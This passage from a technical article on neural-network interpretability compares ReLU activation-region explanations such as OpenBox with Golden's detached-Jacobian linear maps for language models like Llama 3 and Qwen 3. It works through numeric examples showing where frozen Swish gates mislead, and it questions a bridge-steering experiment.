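Szymanski and colleagues make this objection to methods that follow only the active part of a network. They argue that the patterns that switch units off are also meaningful, and apply their decomposition to the inactive units separately. Satkiewicz adds that a unit important for a class may be off because of a small disturbance or because the image lacks that class's features. The soft gates partly restore such a unit if its pre-activation is only slightly negative.

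Inactive units still help determine where the map applies. Sattelberg and colleagues work through an example with six hidden units, three of them on. The effective map uses only the weights of those three, but the region where it holds is defined by six inequalities, three of which come from the units that are off.

OpenBox therefore explains a prediction by giving the effective map and the gate conditions that put the input in its region. Each condition has its own weight for every pixel. For (0.7, 0.25), the complete explanation is that the output is 2x₁ − 2x₂ because x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. In Chu and colleagues' constrained network for coats and pullovers, one region held 18 coats and no pullovers, and two of its conditions required particular first-layer units to be off. Because the weights in that network can't be negative, a unit is off when the image has too little of what it responds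 to. In an ordinary network, a unit can also be off because the image contains something with a negative weight.

The second part of the explanation can get very long. OpenBox drops conditions that the others already imply, and in the constrained networks it needed at most four gates to describe any of the three largest regions. But a large classifier has thousands of gates or more. One way to shorten the list is to keep only the gates needed to prove the predicted class, as Geng and colleagues do when they look for minimal patterns.

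### Smooth gates in language models

Modern language models have no activation regions of this kind. Llama 3 and Qwen 3, for example, use the smooth Swish function, x · sigmoid(x), whose gate can take any value between 0 and 1. Barua and colleagues exclude such units from their method.

Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, freezes the gates anyway. Arcadia Science (2025) traces the approach back to ReLU networks without biases, where the Jacobian times the input gives exactly the output. A language model has more to freeze:

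- the smooth gates in its feed-forward layers;
- the factor by which each normalisation layer divides its input;
- the attention weights, which determine how much each token (a word or word fragment) takes from the others.

Golden runs the model on a text, keeps all these factors at the values they took, and calculates the Jacobian as if they were constants. The result, the detached Jacobian, is one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) by its matrix and adding up the products gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token. There is no offset because the linear layers have no biases.

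An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports that this sum matches the model's own output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. In the later version, which uses 64-bit numbers, the error is below 10⁻¹³. The error shrinks as the precision of the arithmetic increases, so it comes from rounding, and the match itself is an algebraic identity.

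This identity is much weaker than it looks. For example, the Swish gate at x = 1 is sigmoid(1) = 0.731, so the frozen map is 0.731x.

| x | Swish | Frozen map from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.731 |

The frozen map is exact at x = 1 and wrong nearby. Between 1 and 1.1, it underestimates the change in the output by 22%. If g(x) is the gate, the slope of g(x) · x is

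g(x) + x · g′(x),

and freezing the gate drops the second term. For a ReLU, g′ is zero everywhere except at the boundary, so nothing is lost inside a region. For Swish at x = 1, the true slope is 0.928, compared with 0.731 for the frozen map. At x = −2, even the sign is wrong. The frozen slope is 0.119 and the true slope is −0.091, so the frozen map implies that raising x slightly would raise the output, when it would lower it.

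With several inputs, the choice of what to freeze also affects which input gets the credit. Many feed-forward layers multiply a Swish unit by a separate linear function of the input. A simple example is Swish(x₁) · x₂, which equals 0.731 at (1, 1). Freezing the Swish factor there gives the map 0.731x₂, which credits the whole output to x₂, while freezing x₂ and the sigmoid inside Swish gives 0.731x₁, which credits it all to x₁. Both maps reproduce the output exactly at (1, 1). The earlier version of Golden's paper describes freezing the Swish factor for Llama 3.

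Golden warns in both versions of the paper that the map matches the model only at the exact input and fails in its neighbourhood. The earlier title calls the models "locally linear", but the later version calls them "pointwise" linear and says explicitly that they are not piecewise linear. The map needs recalculating for every text because different texts generally produce different gate values. No region contains inputs that share an explanation, so the consistency argument for ReLU networks does not apply.

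Golden suggests that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, not points near them. This is a fair reply to questions about tiny changes to an embedding. But people who want to know why a model predicted a word often ask what it would have predicted if the text had been different. Replacing a word changes the input a lot, and the frozen map is not guaranteed to match the model's output for the new input. The frozen map also doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the attention weights are frozen too. Inactive units leave the same gap in a ReLU network's effective map.

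As a baseline, Golden multiplies the ordinary Jacobian by the input and gets a result far from the output. This comparison is unfair because the ordinary Jacobian needs an offset. With one, it also reconstructs the output exactly and, unlike the detached Jacobian, correctly predicts the effect of small changes to the input.

The detached Jacobian may still reveal something about the computation for one text. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". Golden used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the matrices act most strongly, and translated these directions into the nearest tokens. The input tokens included "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and the output tokens included "most" and "first". Over 100 short phrases, the matrices had very few important directions. For the first token, the average stable rank, a measure of how many directions matter,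 was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

In the most ambitious test, Golden takes the frozen map up to a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of a different text, and mixes the result into the model's activations at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also worked the bridge into unrelated sentences. Golden takes this as confirmation that the maps capture meaning. However, a matrix close to rank one turns almost any input into roughly a multiple of the same vector. If the middle-layer maps are also close to rank one, the method amounts to adding a fixed "bridge" vector, which could work even if the map doesn't describe how the model processes the new text.
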